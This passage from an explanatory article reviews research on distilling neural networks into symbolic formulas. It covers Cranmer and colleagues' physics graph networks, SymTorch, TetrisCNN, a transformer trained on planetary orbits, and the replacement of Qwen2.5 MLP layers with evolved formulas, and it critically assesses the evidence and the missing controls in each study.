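If a unit combines two quantities u and v, its gradient combines their gradients and won't match that of u or v alone, so the search can only return the mixture. In a further experiment, Wetzel's method found x₁x₂ + x₃x₄. This formula shows both products, but the unit has the same activation whether they are 1 and 3 or 3 and 1.

The method removes a distortion only if the network applies it after the mixing. If a unit computes tanh(u) + v, no one-to-one function of the result will remove the tanh. When u is near 0, a small change in u has the same effect as an equal change in v, but when u is 2, it has only about 7% as much effect. The direction of the gradient depends on the ratio of these two effects, so the formula has to include the tanh or something like it.

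The method also has trouble with quantities spread over several units, which Wetzel lists as a limitation. If one unit computes u + v and another computes u − v, half the sum of their activations is u, but analysing either unit alone will return only a mixture of u and v. Such mixing is common in large models.

Physicists can sometimes influence which quantity a neuron encodes through their choice of training data. A change of basis leaves a matrix's trace and determinant unchanged, so a network that has to recognise the same matrix in two bases could use either. In Patel and Wetzel's experiments, the neuron encoded the trace, which is easy to compute, until they held the trace fixed in the data. Wetzel and colleagues found that a neuron trained on orbiting particles encoded angular momentum, and that it encoded energy when they held angular momentum fixed. When they held the spacetime interval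 fixed, the network reached only 57% accuracy on test data, barely better than guessing. This is consistent with there being no other invariant.

A network can also have several units at the bottleneck. Wetzel and colleagues expect this to improve accuracy, and suggest keeping the activations readable by forcing them to be uncorrelated. *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics* (2025), a review, describes loss functions that let a network learn several independent conserved quantities. All these remedies involve training a new network, so they don't help explain one that already mixes its quantities.

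### Fitting the distortion afterwards

A formula found from gradients shows which inputs a unit distinguishes, but not the value it outputs. At (1, 2), x² + y² is 5 and the unit in the opening example outputs 0.76, so a replacement test with this formula would give the next layer a value more than six times too large. The method also loses constants. The search recovered x₁² + 2x₂² but not the threshold of 1, which the formula needs to classify anything. The method is useless for a unit that depends on a single input, because a normalised gradient in one dimension can only be 1 or −1.

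The missing φ is a function of one variable, which makes it much easier to find than g. Udrescu and colleagues replace all the original variables with the value of the formula they have found and run a second search on that. Wetzel proposes the same for networks that predict a number. If a network has learned

a / (exp(bx₁ + c sin(dx₂)) + 1),

the gradients lead to z = x₁ + (c/b) sin(dx₂), and an ordinary one-dimensional search then has to find only a / (exp(bz) + 1).

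In the opening example, the second search would return tanh(g/5), and the complete formula would have the same 10 nodes as one fitted directly to the activation. But splitting the task replaces one large search with two smaller ones and lets a reader study the quantity separately from its distortion. For a replacement test, φ doesn't need a formula, since a table of activations at different values of g, with interpolation between them, would do. The table can't make up for a wrong g, because no function of g can reproduce different activations for two inputs with the same g. This happens with x² in the example of the unit that treats positive and negative x differently.

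## Physics networks, where a short formula is known to exist

Researchers who simulate a physical system know the law behind the data, and they can build a network with a component that should learn it. Physics is therefore a favourable test for evolved formulas, because a short formula exists and researchers can recognise it when the search finds it. Knowing the law also makes it easy to accept a formula because it matches the law, without checking that it matches the network.

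### Messages that behave like forces

Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, trained graph networks on simulations of four or eight particles that push or pull on one another. Each particle is a node in the graph. A small network called the edge model takes the properties of two particles and returns a vector, called the message. The graph network adds up the messages to each particle, and a second small network, the node model, predicts the particle's acceleration from this sum and the particle's own properties. Newtonian mechanics has the same structure, because the forces on a body add up to a net force, and dividing that by the body's mass gives its acceleration. But the training targets are only accelerations, so the training data don't specify what a message should contain.

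A short argument shows why the messages may come to resemble forces anyway. Leave mass aside, and suppose the network predicts perfectly for any number of particles. If a particle has one neighbour, the node model φ has to turn that neighbour's message e₁ into the force f₁. With two neighbours it receives e₁ + e₂ and has to return f₁ + f₂. Therefore

φ(e₁ + e₂) = φ(e₁) + φ(e₂),

which makes φ linear in the messages. If a message has as many components as the force (two in a flat world, three in space), φ can normally be inverted, and each message is a rotated or stretched version of the force. If a message in a flat world has 100 components, φ can ignore 98 directions, and the message may contain anything at all in those.

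Cranmer and colleagues compared four ways of training. The first left 100 message components unconstrained, and the second, the bottleneck, allowed only two or three. The third, the L1 penalty, added the average absolute size of the 100 components to the training loss, which drives most of them to zero. The fourth, the KL penalty, made each component noisy and penalised differences from a standard bell curve. The table covers four forces, each in two and three dimensions: the force between charges, a force proportional to 1/r, a force proportional to 1/r², and a spring force.

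| Messages | R² of a linear fit to the true force | Force laws recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 0.000 to 0.036 | 0 of 8 |
| Bottleneck | 0.947 to 1.000 | 8 of 8 |
| L1 penalty | 0.977 to 1.000, but below 0.01 for charges | 6 of 8 |
| KL penalty | 0.185 to 0.883 | 4 of 8 |

The unconstrained networks predicted accelerations about as well as those with a bottleneck, so one can't tell from a network's accuracy whether its messages have a short formula.

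For the symbolic regression, Cranmer and colleagues recorded the most variable message component for 5,000 pairs of particles and fitted a formula to it, using PySR for the table and an older program, Eureqa, for their worked examples. For a spring in two dimensions, the L1 network gave

0.60Δx + 1.36Δy − (0.60Δx + 1.37Δy)/r − 0.0025,

where Δx and Δy are the displacements between the particles and r is their distance. Apart from rounding and the tiny constant, this is (0.60Δx + 1.37Δy)(1 − 1/r), the force of a spring of rest length 1 as seen along one direction. The search had some help, since it received Δx, Δy and r in place of the raw positions.

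The rule for choosing a formula from the Pareto front, which is the same as PySR's score, can miss part of a law. On the published list for the 1/r² force in two dimensions, the score is highest for −142m₂Δy/r³, which has a complexity of 12 and an error of 160. This formula has the right power of r but leaves out Δx. A formula with both displacements, (6.07 + 19.9m₂Δx − 154m₂Δy)/r³, has an error of 18, but its complexity of 20 gives it a slightly lower score.

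### From N² candidates to 2N

The graph network also makes the search much smaller. Cranmer and colleagues illustrate this with a quantity z that depends on 100 vectors through

z = f(g(x₁) + g(x₂) + … + g(x₁₀₀)).

Suppose there are N = 10⁹ candidate formulas for f and as many for g. The data contain the inputs and z but not the values of g, so a direct search can test a candidate for g only together with a candidate for f, which makes N² = 10¹⁸ pairs. A trained network with the same structure supplies the missing intermediate values. The search can then fit g to the output of one part and f to the output of the other, with 2N = 2 × 10⁹ candidates in total. At a million candidates a second, checking all the pairs would take about 32,000 years, and checking the two lists separately would take 33 minutes.

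Genetic programming doesn't check every candidate, so these figures only indicate the scale of the problem. But when Cranmer and colleagues ran Eureqa directly on the properties of all the particles in a six-body system, it settled on a meaningless formula that fitted the data badly. Splitting the search between two functions helps only if the network has learned them separately. It did not help with the unconstrained networks, because no law could be recovered from their messages.

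### A formula for dark matter

Cranmer and colleagues also tried the method where nobody knew the law. Dark matter gathers in clumps called halos, and they wanted to predict the excess density of matter at each halo from the properties of the halos around it. Their data came from a simulation with 215,854 halos. A graph network with an L1 penalty ended up using one of its 100 message components, while the other 99 varied less than a millionth as much. Symbolic regression on that component and on the node model gave

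δᵢ = C₁ + eᵢ / (C₂ + C₃Mᵢ), with eᵢ = Σⱼ (C₄ + Mⱼ) / (C₅ + (C₆rᵢⱼ)^C₇),

where δᵢ is the excess density at halo i, Mᵢ is its mass and rᵢⱼ is its distance from halo j.

The formula's average error is 0.088, compared with 0.121 for a hand-designed formula that adds up the masses of all halos within a fixed distance. The two formulas behave similarly because the fitted value of C₇ is about 20. With so high a power, a neighbour's distance hardly matters inside a certain radius, and neighbours well beyond it contribute almost nothing.

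Only the form of this formula comes from the network. Cranmer and colleagues refitted its constants to the simulation data, because otherwise the errors of the network and of the symbolic regression would accumulate. The error of 0.088 therefore measures how well the formula describes halos and is only weak evidence of how well it describes the network.

They then repeated the procedure without the densest fifth of the halos. The search returned a formula of the same form, and they fitted its constants to the remaining halos.

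| | Error on the training halos | Error on the densest halos |
|---|---|---|
| Graph network | 0.0634 | 0.142 |
| Formula | 0.0811 | 0.0892 |

The formula is worse than the network on familiar halos and much better on unfamiliar ones.

### SymTorch: wrap, record, fit, swap

Tan and colleagues built SymTorch to apply this approach to any part of a network written in PyTorch, a common programming library. The user wraps the chosen part and runs the network on sample data while SymTorch records the part's inputs and outputs. PySR then fits formulas to these records. The user chooses a complexity from the Pareto front or lets PySR select one by its score, and SymTorch replaces the original part with the formulas. The user can then retrain the rest of the network or restore the original part.

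Tan and colleagues repeated the particle experiments in two dimensions and added a new pruning method to limit the messages. It starts with 100 message components and gradually removes the least variable ones during training until two are left. They say this avoids having to know the number of dimensions beforehand, but they also describe the pruning as stopping at that number, and they don't explain how a user would find it for an unfamiliar system.

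Each of the four systems has two message components to explain. The search found the right form for all eight components with the bottleneck and with pruning, six with the L1 penalty, four with the KL penalty, and four with no constraint. Some of these successes are partial because the formula contains only Δx or only Δy.

The formulas for the 1/r and 1/r² forces lack m₁, the mass of the particle that receives the message, although the true force is proportional to it. Tan and colleagues explain that the edge model can compute the acceleration due to each neighbour instead of the force, so the node model does not need to divide by m₁. Adding m₁ to the formula would bring it closer to the textbook law but make it a less accurate description of the network. Neither they nor Cranmer and colleagues report how well the particle networks predict accelerations with the formulas in place, so the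 evidence is limited to how well the formulas match the activations and how they compare with the known law.

Tan and colleagues also distilled whole networks. They trained physics-informed neural networks on only ten data points each, using a training loss that penalises departures from a known differential equation. They then recorded the networks' outputs on 5,000 sampled inputs and fitted formulas to them.

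| System | Exact solution | Formula found |
|---|---|---|
| Heat in a rod | sin(πx)·e^(−1.974t) | sin(3.144x)·e^(−1.981t) |
| Travelling wave | sin(πx)·cos(2.105t) | sin(3.147x)·cos(2.105t) |
| Damped oscillator | 1.005·e^(−2t)·cos(19.90t − 0.10) | e^(−2.000t)·cos(19.625t) |

All three formulas have a complexity of 13 on SymTorch's scale. The oscillator formula omits the shift of 0.10 and compensates with a slightly lower frequency, which puts it about 10 degrees out of phase with the exact solution at t = 1. Knowledge of the answer again helped the search, because Tan and colleagues added cosine to the operators only for the wave and the oscillator.

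They compare the formulas with the exact solutions but don't report how far the formulas are from the networks' outputs, which can differ from those solutions. The heat network contained a trainable estimate of the diffusivity, the rate at which heat spreads, that ended training at 0.196. The formula implies 0.201, and the true value is 0.200. The formula may reflect the network's output better than that separate estimate does, or the search may have smoothed away some of the network's error.

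### When the formula beats the network

The Lorenz system is a set of three equations whose solutions wind around two lobes without repeating. It is chaotic, so small errors grow quickly. Tan and colleagues simulated one long trajectory and used a random linear map to turn its three coordinates into ten, imitating measurements that hide a simple system. Their network has a linear encoder from ten numbers to three, a small nonlinear network that predicts how those three change, and a linear decoder back to ten. Since the encoder and decoder are linear, the nonlinear network has to represent the dynamics. They distilled it into three formulas that use addition, subtraction and multiplication.

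The distilled formulas needn't match the textbook Lorenz equations, because the encoder learns its own coordinates. But the Lorenz equations have no terms above second degree, and a linear change of coordinates can't introduce any. Two of the three formulas contain higher-degree terms, such as a small multiple of x₁x₂², which must come from the network's errors or from the search.

With the formulas in place, the mean squared error on the later half of the trajectory rose from 8.18 to 15.65. Retraining the encoder and decoder around them reduced it to 12.66. These errors are small compared with the variance of about 8,600, so the formulas pass the replacement test on familiar data. But on 200 new trajectories with random starting points, the network had a much larger average error than the formulas, whether or not the encoder and decoder had been retrained around them. Tan and colleagues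 suggest that the network had overfitted to its one trajectory and learned piecewise rules that don't generalise.

Such formulas can't also describe the network accurately on the new trajectories. For example, if the true value is 10, the network returns 14 and the formula returns 11, the formula is off by 1 but differs from the network by 3. In general, the average distance between the formula's outputs and the network's is at least the difference between their average errors. For the densest dark-matter halos, this distance is at least 0.142 − 0.089 = 0.053, more than a third of the network's error.

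The Lorenz formulas may be faithful near the training trajectory, but they are not faithful wherever they are much more accurate than the network. If the network does use piecewise rules, the formulas omit part of what it computes. A physicist looking for the law would want those rules left out, but the formulas would mislead someone who wanted to know where the network fails.

*Distilling neural networks into equations to predict planetary instability* (2026) treats a network's accuracy as an upper bound for equations with the same structure, and uses it to choose a structure before searching for formulas. This bound is reasonable for data like the training data, but the dark-matter and Lorenz formulas are more accurate than their networks on unfamiliar data. The paper also reports two failed attempts, one to distil only the network's confident predictions and one to find equations for when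 it would be confident.

### TetrisCNN: a network built to be read

*Speak so a physicist can understand you!* (Cybiński, Enouen and colleagues, 2024) presents TetrisCNN, a network for spin systems, which are grids or chains of tiny magnets that each take the value +1 or −1. Physicists want to know at what field strength or temperature such a system changes phase, and which average property of the spins changes with it. TetrisCNN has several parallel branches. Each branch slides a window of a particular shape across the spins, computes a number at every position and averages the results into one activation. These activations form a bottleneck, from which ordinary layers predict the field strength or the inverse temperature.

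Because S² = 1 for every spin, any function of one spin can be written as a + bS, and any function of two spins as a + bS₁ + cS₂ + dS₁S₂. A branch's activation can therefore only be a weighted sum of average products of spins, which physicists call correlators. A penalty on the size of each activation, stricter for larger windows, switches off branches whose contribution a smaller window could supply. In each of three experiments, one branch remained active.

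| Data | Active window | Formula for the activation | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum spin chain, measured along z | one spin | −1.176 × average spin + 0.426 | 1.00 |
| Same chain, measured along y | two neighbours | 0.122 × average product of neighbours + 0.0015 | 1.00 |
| Two-dimensional gauge model | 2 × 2 square | 4.95 × average product of four spins − 0.322 | 0.99 |

Ordinary linear regression was enough to find these formulas. Cybiński and colleagues needed PySR only for the step from the bottleneck to the network's output, where R² was between 0.97 and 1.00. That step has only one input variable when a single branch is active. They fitted averages over many snapshots of the spins, so the high R² doesn't show how closely the formulas match the network on a single snapshot.

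The penalty also affects which formula describes the network. When Cybiński and colleagues penalised all windows equally, the networks trained on the spin chain mostly used windows of three spins, often together with others. A stronger preference for small windows led to the formulas in the table, with only a slight loss of accuracy for the data measured along z. For the data measured along y, too strong a preference sharply reduced accuracy and made the choice of window vary between training runs. Networks trained on the same data can therefore need different formulas, and the simplest formula describes only the networks whose training pushed them towards it.

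### Accurate orbits without a law of gravity

Transformers have no component designed to represent force. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on ten million sequences of planetary positions. It predicted the next position with an R² above 0.9999. They then trained it further to predict the strength of the gravitational force on a planet, and used PySR to express these predictions as a formula in terms of the two masses and the distance.

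In Newton's law, the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r². PySR returned a different formula for each of five samples, and none was close to the law. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which leaves out the distance and one of the masses. Another was sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁). As a control, Vafa and colleagues used a simple model that is given the masses and positions directly and predicts from the two most similar training examples. PySR recovered Newton's law from this model's predictions in all five samples, so the amount of data and the search settings were sufficient to find it.

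The five formulas probably disagree because none of them fits well. When no short formula fits, the search still returns one, and small differences in the data can decide which. Vafa and colleagues conclude instead that the transformer behaves as if it used a different law for each sample. The evidence doesn't support a claim that strong, because all five samples are random draws from one test set and the predictions come from one fixed network, whose output for a point doesn't depend on which sample the point ends up in. The published table doesn't give the formulas' errors, which would help to settle the question.

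The control also had an easier task. A planet's path around a much heavier star barely depends on the planet's own mass, so the transformer had little information about one of the variables in Newton's law. Vafa and colleagues partly addressed this by including two known forces from each test system in the training data. They also trained another transformer on pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose motions depend noticeably on both masses. PySR still returned an incorrect formula, m₁/exp(r).

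These formulas describe the outputs of a network after further training on forces, not the activations that the original network used to predict orbits. The original network may not have needed forces at all. *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) examined the transformer that Vafa and colleagues had released. This transformer receives each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate symbols, so it has to learn from the data which symbols stand for neighbouring positions. The best linear prediction of position from its internal vectors for these symbols had an R² of only 0.86. Without accurate positions, it could hardly compute distances or the forces that depend on them.

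Liu and colleagues then trained the transformer with coordinates supplied as ordinary numbers, added noise to the earlier positions so that errors would accumulate less, and varied how many past positions it received. Given a long history, the transformer fitted an ellipse to the orbit and continued the curve, as Kepler did. It developed internal representations of the force when it received only the last few positions. Although both networks predict orbits, a search for Newton's law could succeed only in the one with the short history. The ellipse-fitting network might also have a short formula, but in terms of the orbit's shape and orientation instead of masses and forces.

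### Smoothing the network first

Another way to get shorter formulas is to smooth the network during training. The penalty in *Teaching the Teacher* targets the sharp local changes that short formulas can't follow:

loss = mean squared error + λ × average of ‖J(x)‖²,

where J(x), the Jacobian, is the vector of the output's slopes along each input. Here λ sets the strength of the smoothing. The penalty applies only at the training points, so the function can still change sharply between them. An alternative, the Lipschitz penalty, limits how much each layer's weights can stretch a vector, which restrains the function everywhere.

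The 2026 version of the study covers 20 public regression datasets, including house prices, fuel consumption and power plant output, with 50 runs on each. The networks had two hidden layers of 100 ReLU units. gplearn evolved the formulas with a population of 1,000 over only ten generations, using the four arithmetic operators. With ordinary networks, the formulas had an average R² of about 0.35. The Jacobian penalty raised this by 0.053 and the Lipschitz penalty by 0.036.

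The Jacobian penalty helped on every dataset, but more than half of its total gain came from three of them, and the median gain was about 0.03. These improvements are much smaller than the 120% average in the study's first version. Some of the gain may come from extra attempts, because the researchers tried eight values of λ for the smoothed networks in each run and kept the one that did best on the training data.

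Smoothing can change a network considerably. In a separate test on California house prices, a Jacobian penalty with λ = 0.3 reduced the average size of the network's slopes from 34.9 to 0.39 and its R² from 0.77 to 0.56. A formula evolved directly from the data reached an R² of 0.43. The smoothed network is therefore a better starting point for a predictive formula than its accuracy suggests, but it computes a different function from the original.

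In Cranmer and colleagues' particle experiments, the limits on messages also change the network. The KL penalty made predictions much worse, raising the error for the 1/r force in two dimensions from 0.077 to 3.5. But the bottleneck and the L1 penalty reduced accuracy only slightly, because under the true law only a few numbers pass between particles. Smoothing a network that predicts house prices has no such justification, because a sharp change in price may be real. A formula for the smoothed network explains that network, so if the original stays in use, the formula has to be checked against the original's outputs. The R² values in *Teaching the Teacher* can't replace that check, because they measure how well the formulas predict the data.

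## Replacing MLP layers of a language model with formulas

No textbook law describes what a layer of a language model should compute, so we can judge a formula for a layer only by comparing it with that layer. Tan and colleagues did this with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a language model with about 1.5 billion weights. In the first version of their experiment, they replaced three MLP layers with evolved formulas. In the latest version, they test all 28 layers one at a time and replace up to ten together.

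The model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and carries a vector of 1,536 numbers for each token from layer to layer. Each of its 28 blocks changes this vector twice. First the attention part adds information from earlier tokens. Then the MLP layer adds something that it computes from the token's own vector:

new h = h + MLP(norm(h)),

where h is the token's vector and norm rescales it. The MLP layer expands the 1,536 numbers to 8,960 and reduces them to 1,536 again, which takes about 41 million weights.

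### Eight formulas for each layer

To avoid fitting 1,536 formulas in 1,536 variables for each layer, Tan and colleagues first compressed the data with PCA. They ran the model on about 178,000 tokens of Wikipedia text from a dataset called WikiText-2, recorded the inputs and outputs of the MLP layers, and kept 32 principal components for the input and eight for the output. The replacement for a layer is then

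MLP(x) ≈ m + V f(U(x − c)),

where x is the layer's input, c is the average input and m is the average output. The table U turns 1,536 numbers into 32, f stands for the eight formulas, and the table V turns their eight results back into 1,536 numbers.

PySR fitted each formula to 6,000 randomly chosen tokens over 5,000 iterations, using SymTorch's default operators. In the first version, the search for three layers took seven to eight hours on an Apple M4 Max chip.

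If PySR's default size limit of 30 applied, the eight formulas have at most 240 nodes in total. A 30-node formula has room for only seven terms of the form constant × variable, so it can't give each of the 32 inputs its own coefficient. The replacement also includes U and V, which contain 61,440 numbers. That is a tiny fraction of the layer's 41 million weights but still far too many to read.

### How much worse the model gets

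The unmodified model has a perplexity of 10.79 on held-out Wikipedia text, which is equivalent to the uncertainty of choosing between about 11 equally likely tokens. Tan and colleagues compared the formulas with two controls. One skips the MLP layer, and the other keeps it but compresses its input to 32 components and its output to eight, to measure the damage from compression alone.

They first replaced each layer on its own, then combined the replacements in order of increasing damage, starting with layer 15. The table gives the increase in perplexity.

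| Layers replaced | Formulas | Compression only | Skip | Share of skip damage that the formulas avoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.444 | 0.451 | 0.565 | 21% |
| 4 | 2.547 | 2.955 | 3.815 | 33% |
| 7 | 6.375 | 10.059 | 9.262 | 31% |
| 10 | 19.723 | 58.727 | 40.816 | 52% |

Replacing layers with formulas raises perplexity less than skipping them, however many layers are replaced, so the formulas carry some information about what the layers contribute. But when one layer is replaced, the formulas avoid just over 20% of the increase caused by skipping it. The real layer avoids only 20% when its input and output are compressed, so even a perfect copy of the compressed layer would explain only a small part of the original layer's effect on perplexity.

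The rise from 21% to 52% is partly due to measuring the damage in perplexity, which is the exponential of the average loss. The loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. If the damage is measured by the increase in average loss instead, the formulas avoid 21% of the damage from skipping one layer, 30% for four layers, 25% for seven and 34% for ten.

The order of replacement favours the formulas, because Tan and colleagues ranked the layers by how little damage the formulas did. Skipping might look better if it had its own ranking. On the other hand, a formula has little to explain in layers that the model can do without. In the first version, Tan and colleagues took three evenly spaced layers, 7, 14 and 21. On the text used for fitting, the formulas raised perplexity by 3.63 and the skip control raised it by 8.12, so the formulas avoided 55% of the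 damage from skipping. In the later version, they avoided 27% of it for the three least damaging layers.

The skip control may not be equivalent to removing the MLP layer, although Tan and colleagues describe it as an identity function that in effect does so. The code for the first version, astroautomata's *LLM PCA + Symbolic Regression Experiments*, sets the layer's output equal to its input. The block then adds that output to h, so the control adds a rescaled copy of the token's vector, whereas removing the layer would add zero. If the later version works the same way, the damage reported in the skip column could be higher or lower than the damage from removing a layer.

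Tan and colleagues also present the formulas as a way to make the model faster. Replacing seven layers raises its speed by 18.7%, though skipping those layers raises it by 19.6%. They report that the models with one to seven replaced layers lie on the Pareto front of speed and perplexity among models of similar size, but their benchmark supports this only up to four layers. With five layers replaced, the model has the same perplexity as Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, 14.21, but Llama is 14% faster.

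### Whether compression is the bottleneck

Tan and colleagues conclude that compression, not the formulas, causes most of the loss in quality, because the two do almost the same damage in most of their tests. The single-layer results seem to support this conclusion. In 24 of the 25 layers from 2 to 26, the damage from the formulas differs from the damage from compression by less than 0.07.

But two replacements can raise perplexity equally while making different errors. If the formulas faithfully copied the compressed layers, they should also raise perplexity by about as much when many layers are replaced. With ten layers replaced, compression raises perplexity by 58.7 and the formulas raise it by only 19.7. With seven or more, running the real MLP layers on compressed data is worse than skipping them. The formulas don't have this problem, so they can't be reproducing what the compressed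 layers do when this many are replaced.

One possible reason is that the formulas had a different target. Tan and colleagues say they fitted the formulas to the layer's compressed outputs, but the layer could have computed those outputs from the original inputs or from the compressed ones. Suppose a layer computes x + y², where y follows a standard normal distribution, and compression keeps x but replaces y with its average of 0. The compressed layer returns x, with a mean squared error of 3. A formula fitted to the layer's true outputs would be x + 1, because y² is 1 on average, and its mean squared error is 2. So a formula can be closer to the original layer than the compressed layer is, even though both receive the same information.

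Another possible reason is that errors build up. Tan and colleagues fitted the formulas for each layer to activations from the intact model. When earlier layers have been replaced, later ones receive inputs unlike those used for fitting. A real MLP layer may respond to these inputs in complicated ways, while a short formula that uses only a few of the 32 components may respond much less, and a constant wouldn't respond at all. The formulas' advantage with ten layers might therefore come from responding less to the changed inputs.

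The results for other amounts of compression also suggest that lost information is only part of the problem. With the number of input components fixed, perplexity first fell and then rose as Tan and colleagues kept more output components. If compressing the output only removed useful information, keeping more components should always lower perplexity. They suggest that the extra components bring back badly behaved directions. A real layer whose input has lost 1,504 directions will make errors in its output, and keeping more of the output retains more of those errors.

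Training a small neural network to predict the same eight outputs from the same 32 inputs would be a better test of the bottleneck. If the network did no better than the formulas, the compression would be the limit. If it did much better, the formulas would be losing information that the 32 components still contain.

### The failure in layer 1

In layer 1, the second layer of the model, the formulas are the main problem. Compression alone raises perplexity by 4.8, while the formulas raise it by 1,982. In layer 0, compression also causes a large increase, 89.6, compared with 106.7 from the formulas. The last layer, layer 27, is also harder to replace than the middle ones, with increases of 5.9 from compression and 6.3 from the formulas.

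Very large activations could explain the result in layer 1. According to *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026), which mainly studies Llama and Qwen models, some activations in the intermediate layers are several orders of magnitude larger than typical ones. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) traces them to a single MLP layer, which produces them when one number in its input passes a threshold. They usually occur on the first token of a text and then pass through the middle layers almost unchanged.

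The rest of the model depends on these values. Later tokens attend heavily to the first token, a pattern called an attention sink. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that attention sinks consistently appear in the layers after the one where the first token's activations become this large.

If layer 1 is where this happens in Qwen2.5-1.5B, the two figures make sense together. PCA would keep the direction with the huge values, so compression would do limited damage, but the formulas would have to reproduce an effect that is absent for nearly every token. Tan and colleagues computed perplexity on chunks of 1,048 tokens. If they recorded activations in chunks of the same length, a random sample of 6,000 tokens would contain only about six first tokens.

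A formula could miss the switch or approximate it in a way that fails on new inputs. The operator 1/x makes the second error easy to make. For example, 1/(z − 5) gives 1,000 at z = 5.001, which might match a recorded value, but it gives 100,000 at z = 5.00001. SRNet's formula for the logarithm network had the same kind of flaw.

The squared error might not reveal a problem. Suppose six of 6,000 tokens have an output of 1,000, and the outputs for the rest have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The six large values then account for 99.9% of the total variance, so a formula that gets those six right and returns a constant for every other token would have an R² of 0.999, even though it captures none of the variation among the rest.

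One could test this explanation by using the real layer for the first token of each chunk and the formulas for all the others. If the increase in perplexity fell to around 4.8, wrong values on the first token would be responsible for the larger increase. If it stayed near 2,000, the formulas would be producing wrong values on ordinary tokens.

### What a constant or a straight line would achieve

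The most important missing control is replacing the layer with a constant. If all eight formulas returned zero, the replacement would output m, the layer's average output, for every token. That may already be better than skipping the layer, because the rest of the model was trained with that average present. Tan and colleagues don't report this control in their detailed results, so it is unclear how much of the 21% comes from the formulas and how much from m.

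Formulas and compression may also do such similar damage because neither adds much to a constant, the average output. Both would then do about as much damage as that constant alone, whether or not their outputs are similar.

The next control would be a linear map from the 32 input components to the eight outputs. Ordinary least squares finds the best values for its 264 coefficients and constants almost instantly. If the map did as well as the evolved formulas, there would be no evidence that the formulas' sines, exponentials and products describe anything in the layer.

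Experiments on other models suggest that a linear control would be hard to beat in many layers. *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* (Balogh, 2026) replaced single MLP layers in GPT-2 and Pythia models with linear maps that use the full vectors. Replacing any one layer raised perplexity by at most 3.7% in GPT-2 Large, and replacing any one of layers 7 to 15 raised it by less than 4% in Pythia-2.8B. When Tan and colleagues replaced each of their ten chosen Qwen layers alone, perplexity rose by between 4.1% and 5.5%. The comparison is loose, because the models differ and a linear map for Pythia-2.8B contains about 6.6 million numbers.

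Balogh also found that one or two layers in a model can be much harder to replace than the rest. Replacing layer 0 of Pythia-2.8B raised perplexity by 513%, and replacing layer 2 of Pythia-160M, the worst layer in that model, raised it by 118%. So replacing an early layer can fail even without evolved formulas, but in Qwen's layer 1 the enormous gap between the results for formulas and for compression still suggests that the formulas caused the failure.

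*How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?* (Whipp, 2026) measured how well a linear map matches each MLP layer in three small models. The share of variance the map explains on held-out activations varies irregularly from layer to layer. In GPT-2, it is 0.996 in layer 2 and 0.22 in layer 8. The table shows two layers from each model, with the increase in perplexity after the linear map replaces the layer.

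| Model | R² in layer 1 | Perplexity increase | R² in layer 10 | Perplexity increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.95 | 1.1 | 0.67 | 5.5 |
| Pythia-160m | 0.45 | 63 | 0.86 | 12 |
| llama-160m | 0.47 | 19 | 0.56 | 8.8 |

The activation-matching error does not reliably predict how much damage replacing a layer does. In layer 10, the linear map matches Pythia's activations much better than llama's, but replacing the layer damages Pythia more. This is partly because the models start from different perplexities. R² also gives most weight to the outputs that vary most, and in GPT-2's layer 1 a single output has about 100 times the median variance.

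Whipp then tested whether products of inputs could account for what the linear maps missed. Adding 16 products of weighted sums of the inputs raised R² by less than 0.01 in the typical layer and by at most 0.13. Formulas made of sums and a few products are therefore unlikely to describe the missing part in most of these layers. SymTorch can also use sines, exponentials and 1/x, which Whipp's test doesn't cover.

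The linear control has to be fitted properly, because a badly trained one would make almost any evolved formula look impressive. When Whipp trained a linear map for GPT-2's layer 1 in 3,000 small steps, its R² reached only about 0.25, whereas the exact solution has an R² of 0.95.

The inputs that need more than a linear map are hard to describe. Balogh trained a simple classifier to choose between the linear map and the real MLP layer for each token. In GPT-2 Medium, it could send 25% to 56% of tokens to the linear map while raising perplexity by less than 1%. But lists of words that seemed to need the real layer did not hold for new text. When most of a layer's computations are nearly linear, a random sample used to fit a formula contains few of the cases that a linear map gets wrong.

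### A control with the wrong explanation

Researchers can also test explanations of other parts of the network as replacements. In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) did this for attention heads, which determine how much each token draws on earlier ones. They showed a language model a summary of a head's attention patterns and asked it to write a short Python program that reproduces them from the text. The method searches for programs, but a language model proposes the candidates and there is no evolving population.

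They scored each program by its overlap with the head's real attention pattern. The best program for each head overlapped by an average of 69% in GPT-2, 74% in TinyLlama-1.1B and 79% in Llama-3B. Replacing a quarter of the heads with programs raised perplexity by as little as 16% on average.

Hayes and colleagues compared this with setting the heads' contributions to zero and with inserting programs from the wrong category. With the wrong programs, perplexity rose by more than 1,000% before they had replaced a tenth of the heads, which shows that the programs' content matters. But in TinyLlama, the right programs were no better than zeroing for roughly the first quarter of the heads. They suggest that many of the heads they replaced first are attention sinks, which the model hardly needs.

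The same could be true of Tan and colleagues' results, because they too began with the layers whose replacement did the least damage. An equivalent control would be to put layer 17's formulas into layer 15. If perplexity rose no more than it does with layer 15's own formulas, layer 15's own formulas would not be specific to it.

A program can also match a component well without identifying what is special about it. For 95.8% of the heads in GPT-2 and 99.9% of those in TinyLlama, the program with the largest overlap was one that the language model had written for a different head.

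### Formulas without named variables

In their detailed results, Tan and colleagues report the language model's perplexities and speeds, but not the formulas or their errors in matching the activations. The code repository for the first version lists saved formula files, so others could examine the formulas for those three layers.

Reading the formulas would be only the first step, because their variables have no known meaning. Each variable is a weighted sum of 1,536 activations, and PCA chooses the weights to capture variance, regardless of meaning. V then spreads each formula's result over 1,536 numbers. Sparse features, which researchers can often label, would be one alternative to principal components.

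The formulas might also describe the layer only on Wikipedia text. Tan and colleagues fitted and tested them on the same kind of text, and acknowledge that performance may fall further on other text or tasks. Code, for example, could produce activations that vary along directions the 32 components leave out.

### Transformers with fewer or better-defined variables

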